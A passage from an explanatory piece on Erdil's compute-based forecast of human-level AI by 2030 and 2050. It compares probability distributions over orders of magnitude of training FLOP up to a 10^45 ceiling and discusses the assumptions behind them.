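With *s* = 30, this is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halved it to allow for errors in the model and got a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thought the true figure was significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

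Lowering the starting point from 10³⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 10,000, reduces the chance only from 20% to 16%. The assumption that the probability is spread evenly across orders of magnitude matters far more. The next table compares it with two alternatives, in which the probability per order of magnitude either rises steadily from zero at the starting point or falls steadily to zero at 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

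| Spent so far | Rising towards 10⁴⁵ | Even | Falling towards 10⁴⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5% | 16% | 29% |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 3% | 18% | 32% |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 4% | 20% | 36% |

Researchers may need only a tiny fraction of the 10⁴⁵ FLOP ceiling, because evolution tries changes blindly, while they partly understand what they are doing and can copy ideas from the brain. But we could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution succeeded, and if it was very lucky here, a search without that luck might need even more than the ceiling. Nobody has data that would settle this. The choice of a logarithmic scale is also an assumption. If the amount needed were equally likely to be any number of FLOP up to 10⁴⁵, the chance of reaching it by 2030 would be about one in a trillion.

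Oddly, the even distribution also makes success in the next stage more likely after each failure, because the ceiling guarantees that the search will eventually succeed. If the search fails in the first three orders of magnitude, only 12 remain, and the chance of success in the next three rises to 25%, then to 33% and 50% with further failures. A forecaster who doubts the ceiling should instead treat long failure as a sign of a harder problem.

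The formula can be extended to 2050, but the result depends on whether spending keeps growing. If total computation kept growing a thousandfold every five years, it would cross all 15 orders of magnitude by 2050 and the chance would reach 100%. If spending stopped growing in 2030 and only hardware improved, by a factor of 1.4 a year, the total would gain roughly three more orders of magnitude by 2050. That would make six of the 15, for a chance of 40%, or 20% if we halve it as Erdil did.
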